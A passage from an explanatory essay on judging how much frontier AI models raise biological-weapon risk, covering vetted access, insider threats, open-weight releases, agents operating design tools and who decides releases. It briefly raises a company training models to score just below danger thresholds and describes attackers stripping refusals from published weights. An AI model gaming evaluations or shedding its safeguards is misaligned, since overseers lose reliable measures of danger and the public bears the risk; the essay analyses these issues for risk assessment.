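Suppose a company gives 10,000 biologists with doctorates a version of its model that rarely refuses requests. At Righetti's rate of 0.3 per million a year, they would attempt 0.003 attacks a year. By his estimates, about 13% of such biologists could make a virus and manage the practical side without further AI help. If the model doubled that to 26%, access would add about 0.0004 attacks a year, or roughly one every 2,500 years. If biologists attempted attacks ten times as often as he believes, access would add one every 250 years. Even that rate could matter if an attack might kill millions, but releasing the same version to the public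 would give access to far more people who lack only the skill.

The calculation assumes that only people the company approved use the model. A stolen password or a careless reseller would break that assumption, and a state could set up a plausible research institute to get approved. Vetting also does little against a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and an employer like that would pass almost any legitimacy check.

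Trusted access should still include monitoring and a model that itself refuses the most dangerous requests. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused more of the risk questions than its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused 1.8%. A company could reasonably want stricter limits on a stronger model, even for approved laboratories.

### When the safeguards can be removed

All the decisions so far concern models that stay on the company's own servers. When a model's weights are published, g is close to 1 for anyone who can remove the refusals, so the estimate depends on how capable the model is without safeguards and on what else people could already use.

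OpenAI studied this worst case in 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained the larger model, as a well-funded attacker might, to do as well as possible on biological tasks related to creating threats, and let it browse the web. The trained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but OpenAI did not consider the difference a substantial advance. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

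The method is much better than testing how often the original model refuses, since an attacker would remove the refusals first. It also gives an answer before release, when the company can still change its plans. But each comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. o3 had already matched top virologists on a written test, so a model rated "below o3" could still be very knowledgeable.

Comparing each release only with the best open models already available also brings back the problem of small additions. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that is 5% better than the last at some dangerous task, the tenth is about 63% better than the original, a total that only a comparison with a fixed baseline would reveal.

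A company that finds a problem in a closed model can fix it the next day, but published weights stay available while other people develop better ways to train them and better software to run them as agents. An open model can therefore become more dangerous than the worst case measured on release day, so a company should leave a larger safety margin for it than for a closed model with the same score.

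### Agents that use biological tools

Biologists use many specialised AI systems, for example to predict a protein's structure or design a new protein. Most of these tools are hard to use without training, and a language model may be poor at such design work by itself. If testers examine the tools and the language model separately, they can conclude that neither would help a novice much, although a language model acting as an agent and operating the tools might help a great deal.

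Suppose, with invented numbers, that one step of a project requires a design tool. A language model without the tool completes the step 2% of the time. Trained biologists with the tool complete it 60% of the time, but novices with the tool complete it only 1% of the time because they can't prepare the inputs or interpret the results. If an agent could operate the tool as well as a biologist, a novice with both would succeed nearly 60% of the time. Testing the model without the tool and novices with only the tool would not reveal this risk.

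Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that agents can already rebuild some biological AI tools from published papers. When SecureBio had the unsafeguarded variant try this, its scores ranged from 77.9% to 106.6%, sometimes better than the published results. This could weaken one of the simplest protections for a dangerous tool, publishing the method but keeping the program private. If an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper, restricting access to the program mostly delays people.

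An assessor therefore has to test the combinations of tools an attacker could use, which is difficult because 20 tools make 190 possible pairs and new tools keep appearing. Testers could start with the steps at which novices most often fail and ask which tools might help there. They would also have to repeat some tests when an important tool comes out, even if the language model hasn't changed.

Most attackers would still need a person to do the physical work. If automated laboratories that accept remote orders become common, their customer checks will matter more, because those checks would be a barrier to turning a design into a physical product.

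### Who decides, and by what rule

The most common objection is that the developers who choose the tests and interpret the results also profit from the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from training to public release. A Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so its internal process can stop a release. But that case concerned the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would act on a close call about biology.

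Outside evaluators can correct a developer's account, as SecureBio did before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. They can also make errors easier to catch afterwards. On 30 October, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on a SecureBio test, World Class Biology, from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model, unlike those it was compared with, had been able to search the web. This small correction required a record of the test settings. Evaluators still depend on the developer for access and don't make the final decision.

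Critics also object that developers withhold too much. Anthropic removed an entire appendix from its risk report, and OpenAI didn't publish the ideas that its two pandemic experts tried to get from the model. OpenAI's reason is convincing, since a list of promising threats would help people who want to do harm. The companies could still publish how the experts graded the answers and how much time they spent, or let an independent expert read the full version and report whether it supports the conclusion.

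The thresholds are vague, so two careful people who accept every test result can still disagree about whether a model "meaningfully" helps a novice. A numerical threshold on an exam is easier to apply, but the exam measures only part of the danger, and a company could train its models to score just below the threshold. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are a reasonable compromise because they give reviewers a number to react to without defining danger by that number.

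No company has published weights for the different kinds of evidence, and it isn't obvious that any should. A rule that gave the laboratory simulation 30% and the two experts 20% would look objective, but the percentages would be arbitrary. A simpler approach would be for OpenAI to state, before a round of tests, which result on Sequitur's simulation would make it treat a model as Critical unless other evidence clearly contradicted that result. Anthropic could do the same with the feasibility scores for novel weapons. Reviewers would still need judgement, but they could no longer decide what a high score meant after seeing it.
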